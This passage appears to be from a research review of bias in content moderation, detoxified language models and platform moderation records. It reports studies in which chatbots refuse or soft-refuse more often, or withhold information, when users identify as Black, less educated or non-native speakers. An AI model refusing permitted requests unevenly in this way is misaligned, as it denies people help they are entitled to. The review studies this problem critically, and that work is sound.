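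A classifier trained on these tweets could reduce its errors by scoring any mention of Jews higher and any mention of Muslims lower. The minorities who face the most abuse would then have their harmless posts flagged most often, and the classifier might miss hatred of Muslims in Arabic because the training data contained so little of it. Albadi and colleagues used the data to study automated accounts and did not test for these errors, so this risk has not been measured.

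*The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (Kumar, Nandi and colleagues, 2021) presents about 15,000 labelled comments in Hindi, Bangla, Indian English and Meitei, a language of north-eastern India. Many comments mix English with Hindi, Bangla or Meitei. The labels cover aggression, sexism and "communal" bias, which in South Asia usually means hostility between religious communities. Annotators labelled 83% of the comments containing "muslims" as aggressive, sexist or communal, compared with 53% of those containing the singular "muslim" and 44% of those containing "hindu". The researchers had looked for videos and channels that attracted hatred of women and religious minorities, so these figures do not describe Indian social media in general.

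The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect communal hate in the comments, but it was almost no better than a system that labels every comment "not communal". The classifier's micro-F1 scores were 0.86 in Meitei, 0.88 in Bangla and 0.82 for all the languages together, while the other system would score 0.86, 0.89 and 0.80. Micro-F1 equals ordinary accuracy when each comment gets one of two labels, and most comments were not communal, so a system that detects no communal hate can easily score well on a new benchmark like this. Current models would surely do better than this classifier.

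### Caste

Caste is an inherited social rank that still shapes much of Indian life, and abuse based on it is often indirect. Kumar and colleagues added a label for caste and class after reading Bangla comments about Ranu Mondol, who had begged at a railway station before becoming a famous singer. One commenter mocked her by writing that she had never eaten on the floor, only at a dining table, and that this is what happens when a dog gets a taste of ghee. The comment contains no slur, and a moderator would need to know who she was to understand it.

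The annotators often couldn't tell whether such remarks attacked Mondol's caste or her poverty, so the dataset has one label for both. On a trial set of 208 Bangla comments, they agreed less on this label than on any other (alpha of 0.49). Trial sets in Hindi and Meitei contained no casteist comments. Kumar and colleagues reported detection scores for aggression, gender and communal bias but not for caste.

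None of these studies measures the two most important figures, which are how much caste abuse a moderator misses and how often it flags posts in which Dalits (members of castes once treated as untouchable) describe the discrimination they face. A useful test would include both kinds of post and label caste separately from class. It would also need annotators from several castes, because members of a dominant caste may not recognise an indirect insult.

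Research on how language models portray caste does not test whether they can detect caste abuse. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about Indian births, weddings and funerals. Dominant castes and religions appeared far more often than census figures would predict, and asking for a "different" story only partly corrected this. GPT-4 Turbo might still recognise an insult to a Dalit, since writing about a group and detecting abuse of it are separate abilities.

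### Giving a moderator the community's explanations

If a moderation model lacks local knowledge, developers can supply it when the model judges a post, without retraining the model. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mod-Guide*, working with Hindus, the largest religious minority in Bangladesh, and Chakmas, its largest Indigenous ethnic minority. Eleven Hindus and eleven Chakmas collected 132 posts that they found insensitive but that the majority tended to regard as harmless. They explained what was wrong with each post, drawing on scripture, their own experience or documents about Indigenous rights.

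When a user submits a text, the system finds the most similar passages in this collection and gives them to GPT-4 with the text, and GPT-4 writes feedback in Bengali. The community can correct or extend the collection without retraining the model, and a moderator can see which explanation the feedback relied on.

Bangladesh's army has long had a heavy presence in the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where many Chakmas live. One post told people who wanted the army to leave that they had no idea how little they knew. Without the community's explanations, GPT-4 judged the post harmless. When given them, it described the post as possibly dismissive and suggested a more respectful wording. A Chakma expert considered this response more accurate.

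The added explanations did not always help. Another post combined an offensive term for Indigenous people with a sexual insult to Indigenous women, written as Bengali slang in Latin letters. GPT-4 flagged the ethnic term but missed the sexual insult, with or without the explanations. The researchers suggest that the post's picture, which GPT-4 did not receive, might have made the meaning clearer. The script and the slang are also plausible causes, because guard models perform poorly on romanised Hindi.

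Das and colleagues did not measure how accurately the system detects insensitive posts. Two experts, one from each community, compared its feedback with that of GPT-4 alone on ten posts. A separate group of 15 people chose between feedback in the style of a teacher, mediator, judge, representative or protector. Their choices show which styles they preferred, but not whether the explanations helped. Statistical tests showed that the explanations changed GPT-4's wording, but not that they improved it.

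The evaluation also used posts from the same collection that the system searched, so for each post the system could potentially find the post itself and a community member's explanation of why it was hurtful. A moderator on a real platform would mostly face posts that nobody had explained before. The collection contained no harmless posts, so the study can't show whether the explanations made GPT-4 too quick to object to ordinary discussion of Hinduism or Chakma life. Testing the system on new posts, including harmless ones, would address both problems.

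## Experiments on detoxified language models

Researchers give a language model the same texts before and after detoxification, then compare the change in performance across groups to see whether detoxification has made the model worse at handling some communities' language.

### The main methods

A developer can detoxify a trained language model by continuing to train it on inoffensive text. This works because neural networks tend to forget material that is missing from later training data, but the model may also forget a dialect that is rare in the new text. Alternatively, the developer can use a toxicity classifier to filter the training set before training starts. This method is expensive to study because each filtering threshold requires training a new model.

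Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and control its output when it generates text. The simplest is output filtering, in which the model generates several continuations and a classifier picks the least toxic one. Plug and play language models (PPLM) use a classifier to predict toxicity from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model predicts the next word. At each step, PPLM adjusts those numbers to lower the predicted toxicity. GeDi uses a second, smaller language model to estimate which next words would make the text toxic, and lowers their probability.

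Today's chatbots rely heavily on preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Refusal training adds examples of requests that the chatbot should decline. Suppose raters shown two equally good answers prefer the one in more standard English 62% of the time. The reward model would learn to score that answer 0.5 higher, and the chatbot would learn to avoid dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites evidence that reward models have this preference. Joel Mire and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models often give lower scores to texts in African American English (AAE), and that their accuracy is 4% lower on average for these texts.

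### How steering passes on a classifier's bias

In simplified form, GeDi changes the probability of each possible next word w to

P′(w) ∝ P(w) × c(w)^ω

P(w) is the original probability, c(w) is the estimated chance that the text is non-toxic if it continues with w, and ω sets the strength of the detoxification.

In a hypothetical example, a language model has just written "I'm" and gives "finna" (African American English, or AAE, for "about to") a probability of 40% and "going" 60%. The steering model has learned from labels that link AAE with toxicity, so its estimate of the probability that the text is non-toxic, c, is 0.5 with "finna" and 0.9 with "going". When the steering strength, ω, is 0.3, the probability of "finna" falls only to 36%. It falls to 3% when ω is 5, and to about one in 70 million when ω is 30, GeDi's default.

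The detoxified model almost never generates "finna", and it also assigns the word an extremely low probability when it appears in text someone else wrote. In a 15-token tweet, this change alone would roughly triple the perplexity.

The other methods can pass on the same bias. Output filtering discards the continuation with "finna" and keeps a standard one, and filtering the training data leaves fewer examples of the word. With PPLM, the classifier pushes the hidden states away from whatever it associates with toxicity, including the dialect.

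### GPT-2 and paired tweets

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured the damage detoxification did to GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. It tested further training, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering, generating ten continuations per prompt. All four methods used examples of toxic and harmless text from Jigsaw's Civil Comments, excluding comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic.

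The dialect test used pairs of tweets with equivalent content, one in AAE and one in white-aligned English, sorted into toxic and harmless pairs with Perspective. Another dataset consisted of 1,000 harmless tweets containing identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Perplexity rose substantially on toxic tweets, as intended. It also rose on harmless tweets, disproportionately so for those in AAE or with identity terms. For example, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. Output filtering left perplexity unchanged because it only chooses among finished texts, but it may still disadvantage a dialect.

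Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between AAE tweets and their white-aligned equivalents. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE tweets. The ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased ω, which controls the strength of detoxification in GeDi. That ratio came from an extreme setting for this kind of test. For their main comparison, they set ω to 0.3 because the default of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

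Perplexity doesn't show whether a user would notice a difference in the writing, so the researchers also had crowdworkers judge it. They gave each model the first half of each of 50 tweets per dialect and had it generate the next 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the original GPT-2, and chose which was less toxic, more fluent, more relevant to the prompt and closer to its style.

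All the methods reduced toxicity, but they usually lowered quality too. More than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant than GPT-2's, and every method except further training reduced fluency. The results were consistently worse for AAE prompts. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi for relevance half as often on AAE prompts as on white-aligned ones. After one AAE prompt about confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, GeDi continued with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

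That example also shows a weakness in the pairs. The AAE version contained the n-word where the white-aligned version had "guy", so some of the damage may come from a single word the classifier treats as toxic rather than from the dialect's grammar. Xu and colleagues do not report how many crowdworkers knew AAE, but this matters less than it would for ordinary toxicity ratings because each person compared two continuations of the same prompt.

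The researchers attribute the gap to labels that link AAE and identity terms with toxicity. This explanation is plausible because earlier studies had found such links in toxicity data, but the experiment did not test it. Civil Comments consists of comments on news sites, and AAE tweets may differ more from that style than white-aligned tweets do. Further training on such comments could therefore hurt AAE more even if every label were correct. Repeating the experiment with corrected labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

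### A larger model trained on filtered text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different model and data. The DeepMind team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained new versions after removing documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest threshold left only 22% of the documents. The team also tested PPLM and output filtering, alone and in combination.

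The experiments measured the damage from detoxification in loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.1 in loss raises perplexity by about 10%. The standard model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English (AAE), a perplexity of about 252, and 4.77 on white-aligned tweets, a perplexity of about 118. Filtering the training set raised the loss on both, and more on AAE tweets.

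Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. The standard model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414), but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, the standard model did best on sentences about Hispanic Americans, yet filtering worsened its predictions of those sentences the most.

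Some of the overall increase in loss may come from having less training text. The model trained on the most strictly filtered text performed about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. But loss rose by only 7% on the documents with the lowest Perspective toxicity scores, compared with 34% on those with the highest. Perspective scores AAE higher on average, so loss would rise more on AAE.

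Welbl and colleagues warn that a small change in loss doesn't prove that a method is fair. They show that output filtering can raise the loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n

where ε is the lowest share of texts the filter accepts and n is the length of the text in tokens. If a filter rejected 99% of all texts mentioning women, the loss on a 50-token text would rise by no more than 4.6 ÷ 50, or about 0.09. The model would hardly ever mention women, yet the measure would barely change.

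The team then had the standard model and the most strictly filtered one continue tweets in both dialects. The automatic measure is the chance that Perspective scores at least one of 25 continuations above 0.5. The human measure is the average toxicity of single continuations, from 0 if raters found none toxic to 1 if they found all of them toxic.

| | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
|---|---|---|
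| Standard model, automatic | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Filtered model, automatic | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Standard model, human (standard error) | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Filtered model, human (standard error) | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

Perspective rated the output for African American English prompts as more toxic, before and after filtering, while human raters found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects. Welbl and colleagues take this as a sign that automatic scores alone are unreliable.

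They are probably right, but this comparison is weak evidence. If every prompt were equally likely to produce toxic text, automatically measured probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14 for at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that about 1.0% and 0.6% of individual continuations were toxic. The human ratings covered 100 continuations per dialect and had standard errors of three to four percentage points, so they could not detect a difference of about 0.4 points.

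Human raters judged that most of the strongly detoxified models' continuations with the highest Perspective scores (above 0.75) were not toxic. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept optimising the Perspective score at that point would mainly be removing harmless mentions of gay people.

Human ratings of overall quality did not show any of this. On ordinary web prompts, the detoxified models were rated within 4% of the standard model for grammar and within 1% for comprehensibility and consistency. Xu and colleagues had found larger losses, and their results by dialect show why an evaluation of mostly standard English can miss the problem.

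Both studies used models that are small and old by current standards, so the size of the gaps they found is weak evidence of how large the gaps are in today's chatbots. But the way a biased classifier makes a model biased doesn't depend on the model's size, and developers still filter training text.

### Filtered models recognise less abuse

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, partly to test how filtering affects a model's ability to detect abuse. For this test, they started from a version of C4 without the usual word-list filter and removed documents that scored above various Perspective thresholds. They then trained each model further on labelled examples from three toxicity datasets and measured how well it recognised abuse.

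The last two columns give the average change relative to the model trained on all the text.

| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Generating toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents (score below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Documents with a word from C4's list | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

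The strictest filter halved toxic generation but also lowered the average recognition score the most. The drop varied widely between datasets. On ToxiGen the score fell by less than one point, from 91.1 to 90.2, while on the fourth round of Dynahate, which contains examples meant to be difficult for classifiers, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Further training on labelled abuse did not make up for what the filter had removed.

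Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of about a point may be noise. They also measured toxic generation with Perspective, the same tool that had filtered the data, which probably makes the filters look more effective than they are. They recommend keeping toxic text in the training set of a model meant to recognise toxicity, and waiting until a later stage to control what chatbots write. The study did not break down its results by dialect or by the group attacked, so it can't show which communities would lose protection.

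### Refusals by newer models

Preference and refusal training could also make a chatbot less willing to help some users than others. Haq and Saldías describe an earlier study in which Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues added short user biographies to factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers and withheld information more often when the biography described someone with little education, poor English or origins outside the United States. Education is one component of social class, so the study also provides indirect evidence about class.

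Haq and Saldías tested two small open models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. They gave the models openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In three conditions, the user introduced himself as a male sales executive and stated a race or nationality. In the others, the user stated no identity and gave the instruction in AAE, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma received 2,201 openings in each condition.

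| User | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Says he is Black | 28.9% |
| Says he is white | 20.7% |
| Says he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Writes in AAE | 5.4% |
| Writes in standard English | 4.5% |
| Writes in Singlish | 0.8% |

The difference between Black and white users is the clearest finding, because the two introductions differed by a single word, and it is too large to be chance. Race does not explain most of the contrast between the top and bottom halves of the table, since even white users' refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 20.7% when they introduced themselves. The introduction also mentioned a job and asked for help, and either could have affected the response.

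Only 38 of the 1,743 responses counted as refusals openly declined to answer. The other 98% were replies such as a request for the full prompt, which Haq and Saldías call soft refusals. They argue that a real need for clarification would not vary with the user's race, and that users who received soft refusals had to do extra work to get the same answer. It is reasonable to call this worse service, but it doesn't show that safety training caused the difference, because Gemma could also have asked for the full prompt after misreading an unfinished sentence. The model openly declined 15 times for the white user and 7 times for the Black user, so counting only open refusals would not have revealed the disadvantage.

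The dialect results are less informative. Gemma refused 119 times in AAE and 100 times in standard English, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers used only one instruction for each dialect, which they developed with a language model's help and checked against linguistic descriptions, and they left the sentence openings in standard English. The low rate for Singlish may therefore be due to the wording of its one instruction.

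Haq and Saldías also found that responses to the two dialects portrayed people slightly more negatively than responses to standard English did, by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish on a scale from 0 to 1. They interpret this as less protection for dialect speakers, but differences this small would be hard for a reader to notice.

In earlier work that Haq and Saldías also discuss, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback described African Americans positively when a prompt named the group, but still negatively judged people whose writing had AAE features. Preference training had apparently changed the models' responses to the group's name more than their responses to its dialect.

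### Rewriting toxic text

A developer can also rewrite a toxic text instead of deleting it. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, propose this for training data from old books and newspapers, which are too scarce to discard freely. An existing toxicity classifier reacted to capital letters and words such as "army", so they trained their own. Their pipeline keeps mildly toxic passages with a content warning, rewrites the worst ones and returns them to the corpus. Rewriting preserves a passage's subject but can lose the original way of writing.

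The TextDetox competitions test rewriting on shorter texts, mostly from social media and online comments. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, which covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. The organisers chose sentences with vulgar words and left out direct hateful attacks, because such attacks often have no harmless equivalent. According to PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), a rewrite should be non-toxic, keep the content and read fluently.

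*SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 3.7 billion parameters, trained partly on machine-translated examples. The model came first in the competition's automatic evaluation with a score of 0.52 and second in the human evaluation with 0.74. It did best relative to other systems in Ukrainian.

The 2025 competition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), with no training examples for these languages. An entry built on GPT-4o-mini scored 0.82 in Japanese, 0.81 in Spanish, 0.78 in English and 0.67 in Hebrew.

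These scores don't show which languages the system serves best, because the tests differ. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hebrew sentences came from heated arguments on a news forum, and that a language model drafted their rewrites, which people then corrected. One person wrote all the French rewrites and one student wrote all the Japanese ones, so each of those reference sets reflects a single writer's idea of neutral style.

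Neither competition made keeping the writer's dialect a separate criterion. For example, a system could change the invented sentence "he be talkin shit all day" to "he be talkin nonsense all day" or to "He talks nonsense all day". Both versions are inoffensive and fluent and keep the content, but only the first is still in AAE. The organisers do tell human writers to rephrase toxic words and delete them only as a last resort, but this protects the content more than the dialect.

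The Arabic data would allow a direct test, since some of it comes from collections of Levantine and Tunisian posts. A system could turn a Tunisian post into Modern Standard Arabic and still satisfy all three criteria, so Tunisian speakers would have to judge separately whether the rewrite still sounded Tunisian.

The competitions also start from sentences that the organisers selected as toxic. On a platform, a classifier would select the sentences, and it would sometimes send harmless African American English to the rewriting system. An evaluation of such a system would need harmless sentences in several dialects, which the system should return unchanged.

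## Platform records, impact assessments and user surveys

Experiments show what moderation systems can get wrong, but the harm to users depends on the systems that platforms run. Platforms publish little about how those systems treat different communities, so outsiders rely on company-commissioned assessments, leaked documents, users' descriptions of their experiences and reports required by law. Some of the best-documented failures had causes other than classifier errors, such as a shortage of reviewers who knew the language or a rule that treated an ordinary word as dangerous.

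### Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia

In 2017 more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, fled violence in Myanmar, where hatred of them had spread widely on Facebook. The company commissioned BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, to examine its role. After BSR published *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), Facebook agreed that before 2018 it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence.

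Part of the problem was that many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, an encoding for Burmese letters that is incompatible with the international standard, Unicode. Facebook's software could therefore receive the same word as two different strings of characters.

Staffing was a more basic problem. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* recounts that the same investigation found at least 1,000 Burmese posts attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. APC describes a similar shortage in Sri Lanka, where anti-Muslim riots broke out in 2018. A consultancy that Facebook hired found that the company had only two people to review content in Sinhala, the country's most widely spoken language.

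Facebook measured its progress in Myanmar by the share of removed hate speech that its systems found before any user reported it. This share rose from 13% at the end of 2017 to 63% in the third quarter of 2018. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, reported a share of about 98% for Ethiopia between May and October 2021, during a civil war.

In *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), Amnesty International concluded that Meta had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans, an ethnic group on one side of the war in Ethiopia. The title refers to Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor. Attackers killed him in November 2021, after Facebook posts named him and made accusations against him.

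Amnesty's findings and Meta's 98% can both be true, because the percentage leaves out hateful posts that stayed up. If users wrote 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removed 50, of which its software found 49 before users reported them, the published figure would be 98% even though the platform missed 95% of the hateful posts. The real miss rate may be similar. An internal estimate leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen was that Facebook acted on 3% to 5% of hate speech.

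Besides poor detection, Amnesty blamed Facebook's ranking algorithms for spreading inflammatory posts to more people, and the company for responding slowly to reports and having too few moderators for Ethiopia's many languages. A better classifier would have helped with only some of these problems.

### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

BSR's second assessment, *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), compared moderation in Arabic and Hebrew during the fighting between Israel and Hamas. Many Palestinians had complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. BSR found more over-flagging per user in Arabic and more under-protection in Hebrew. It saw no sign of intentional bias but identified several unintentional causes.

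| What BSR found | Kind of cause |
|---|---|
| Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew | Choice of what to build |
| The Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate on the Palestinian dialect | Training data and labels |
| Arabic posts could go to reviewers who did not know the dialect | Staffing |
| A contractor's employee blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque, after taking a term from a US list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades | Human error |
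| Meta banned praise of groups on a list that drew on US terrorist designations, and one of those groups, Hamas, governed Gaza | Policy |

Later accounts sometimes merge these causes. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks*, a summary of a conference panel, uses the classification of the Al-Aqsa Mosque as a terrorist organisation to illustrate the effects of language-model errors. BSR traced the blocking of the hashtag to a person, so a better model would not have prevented it.

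BSR's finding on dialect fits the research on annotators. Meta trained its Arabic classifiers on reviewers' decisions, and BSR thought the classifiers had probably learned the mistakes of reviewers who lacked knowledge of the dialect and culture. BSR had access to internal data, but the published assessment gives no false-positive or miss rates. The assessment shows the direction of the disparity, but not its size or how much each cause contributed.

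Meta has since introduced a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. It has also treated regions differently on purpose. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that Meta normally hid a comment when its software rated it at least 80% likely to break the rules. After Hamas attacked Israel that month, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. Even a classifier that was equally accurate everywhere would hide more harmless comments where the threshold was lower.

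### The leaked figure and the word "shaheed"

The best-known figure on Arabic moderation comes from Haugen's documents. Politico reported in 2021 that Facebook's algorithms for detecting terrorist content had incorrectly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. York and McSherry (2026) call the statistic "jarring" in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*.

The figure probably means that 77% of the Arabic posts deleted by these algorithms were non-violent, which is a precision of 23%. It is unlikely to be a false-positive rate, which would mean that the algorithms deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. A precision of 23% is very poor, but it does not show how likely an ordinary Arabic post was to be deleted. Without the same figure for English, it also does not show how much worse the system served Arabic speakers than English speakers.

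In other cases the software applies a rule correctly, but the rule itself is flawed. "Shaheed", an honorific in Arabic and several other languages, often means "martyr", but people also use it for victims of crime, disasters and accidents. Meta treated the word as praise and removed posts that applied it to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The company told the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

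The Oversight Board's opinion of March 2024 found that the rule restricted speech disproportionately, because it ignored the word's other meanings and also applied to reporting and neutral discussion. The Board advised Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or included a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon. Meta accepted the main recommendation, and the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists the end of the "blanket ban on the term" among the year's changes.

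By Meta's own standard, a news report removed under the old rule was removed correctly. A classifier that applied the rule perfectly would have had 100% precision and still harmed Arabic speakers, as well as Muslims who use the word in other languages. An error rate measured against a platform's policy therefore can't be used to detect unfairness in the policy itself. The Board also asked Meta to publish performance data for the classifiers that enforce this policy, so that people could compare results across languages or regions.

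### What users report

Surveys can reach people whose posts appear in no published record. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (2021), Oliver Haimson and colleagues asked social media users which of their posts and accounts platforms had taken down. Political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported removals more often than others.

Conservative, transgender and Black users reported losing different kinds of content. Conservatives' removed posts included misinformation, hate speech and material that was offensive or allegedly so, and Haimson and colleagues judged that many of these removals followed the sites' rules. Transgender users often lost posts about transgender or queer issues, as well as posts that platforms had labelled "adult" although they complied with the guidelines. Black users' removed posts were frequently about racism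 or racial justice. Haimson and colleagues concluded that transgender and Black users lost posts that were allowed or fell into a grey area more often than conservatives did.

Two groups can have similar removal rates but very different error rates. To separate mistaken removals from correct ones, the survey relied on what participants remembered and chose to disclose, because the researchers did not have the platforms' records. People may leave out the worst things they posted, and most can't tell whether software or a person removed a post. The survey also can't be used to identify abuse that platforms missed, since it asked about removals.

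The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, used surveys and interviews to study content moderation in four languages in 2024 and 2025. Its researchers spoke to moderators, people who post in those languages, and digital rights advocates.

In the study of Maghrebi Arabic, the dialects spoken in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, moderators said they had to judge posts in Arabic dialects they did not know well. BSR had found the same routing problem in 2021. Tamil speakers mix their language with English and often write it in Latin letters, which makes automated moderation harder. Some speakers worried that platforms were suppressing political discussion of Sri Lanka's Tamils. According to the Quechua study, this Andean language receives very little moderation of any kind, and its speakers also face abuse for using it.

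The Kiswahili study, on Kenya and Tanzania, found that large companies either apply one set of rules worldwide or adapt them by region, while JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site, uses local moderators. CDT recommends involving speakers of each language in building and checking moderation tools. Its studies explain how errors arise and how users respond, for example by changing the spelling of words they expect a filter to catch. They do not provide error rates, and their participants may over-represent people who have had trouble with moderation.

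### Error rates in European reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main source of published error rates by language. It requires platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to report indicators of accuracy for their automated moderation, broken down by the EU's 24 official languages. Since July 2025, platforms have had to report accuracy, precision and recall in a common template.

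*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. The table shows the rounded overall figures and the breakdown that each platform reported.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 24 languages |
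| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 22 languages |
| X | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 | By country |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | By country |
| YouTube (users' content) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 | By country |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | None |

Trujillo and colleagues say in one place that LinkedIn's figures are sorted by language and in another that they are sorted by country.

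The overall figures again show that accuracy is a poor guide to how much violating content the systems catch. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, although by its own count its systems missed 48% of violating content. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.99, but its recall means that its automated systems caught only about one in 670 violating items. A recall that low suggests that YouTube was counting something different from the other platforms.

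The Digital Services Act does not specify what platforms should count when they measure accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) pointed out that the Act requires only "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The new template requires each platform to explain its method, but Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, note that a company may still define accuracy as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal. That share rises if users stop appealing or if the company rejects more of their appeals. The alternative, having people review a random sample of decisions again, costs much more.

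Even Facebook's and Instagram's complete breakdowns by language leave out many of the communities at risk. Millions of people in the EU speak Arabic, Turkish, Kurdish or Romani, but these are not official EU languages. The single figure for French combines posts by newspapers with posts by teenagers who mix French and Maghrebi Arabic. None of the required categories covers dialect, religion or class, and figures for English in the EU give no information about African American English.

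The Act also requires platforms to send an explanation of each moderation decision to a public database. The eight social media platforms sent 630 million explanations in the second half of 2025. Researchers cannot use these records to measure errors because they describe the decisions but do not include the posts. The records are also hard to sort by language. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that the optional field for a post's language was empty in about half the records it studied. Only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com filled it in.

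### Meta's new systems

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would gradually hand more enforcement to advanced AI systems and rely less on outside contractors. It said these systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and that they can adapt to regional code words, slang and "niche subcultures".

This claim is about coverage, and a system can perform badly in a language it covers. The 98% is also a share of people online, not of languages. Most Quechua speakers who are online presumably speak Spanish too, so they may count among the 98% whether or not the system understands Quechua. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), misstates the claim as 98% of the languages spoken online, which would be a far greater achievement.

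Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that the company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only after it has consistently outperformed current methods. The page reports test results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation of public figures. Its example of a system picking up cultural nuance is the detection of a fake sporting-goods website, which is little evidence of how well the systems handle slang or dialect.

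By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some types of violation by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, takes these figures from the *Financial Times*. Meta told that newspaper that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations.

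Those are averages, as Meta's later statement to the *Guardian* makes explicit. An invented example shows what an average could conceal. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language. A new system gets 8% wrong in the languages that supply 95% of posts, and 22% wrong in the rest. The overall error rate is then

0.95 × 8% + 0.05 × 22% = 8.7%

That is 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers made, although users of the smaller languages face more than twice as many as before.

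No public evidence shows whether anything like this has happened. Meta does not appear to have published results for the new systems by language, dialect, religion or any other community. The language figures in its European reports end in December 2025, before the announcement. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a global precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, up from more than 90% and more than 87% in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

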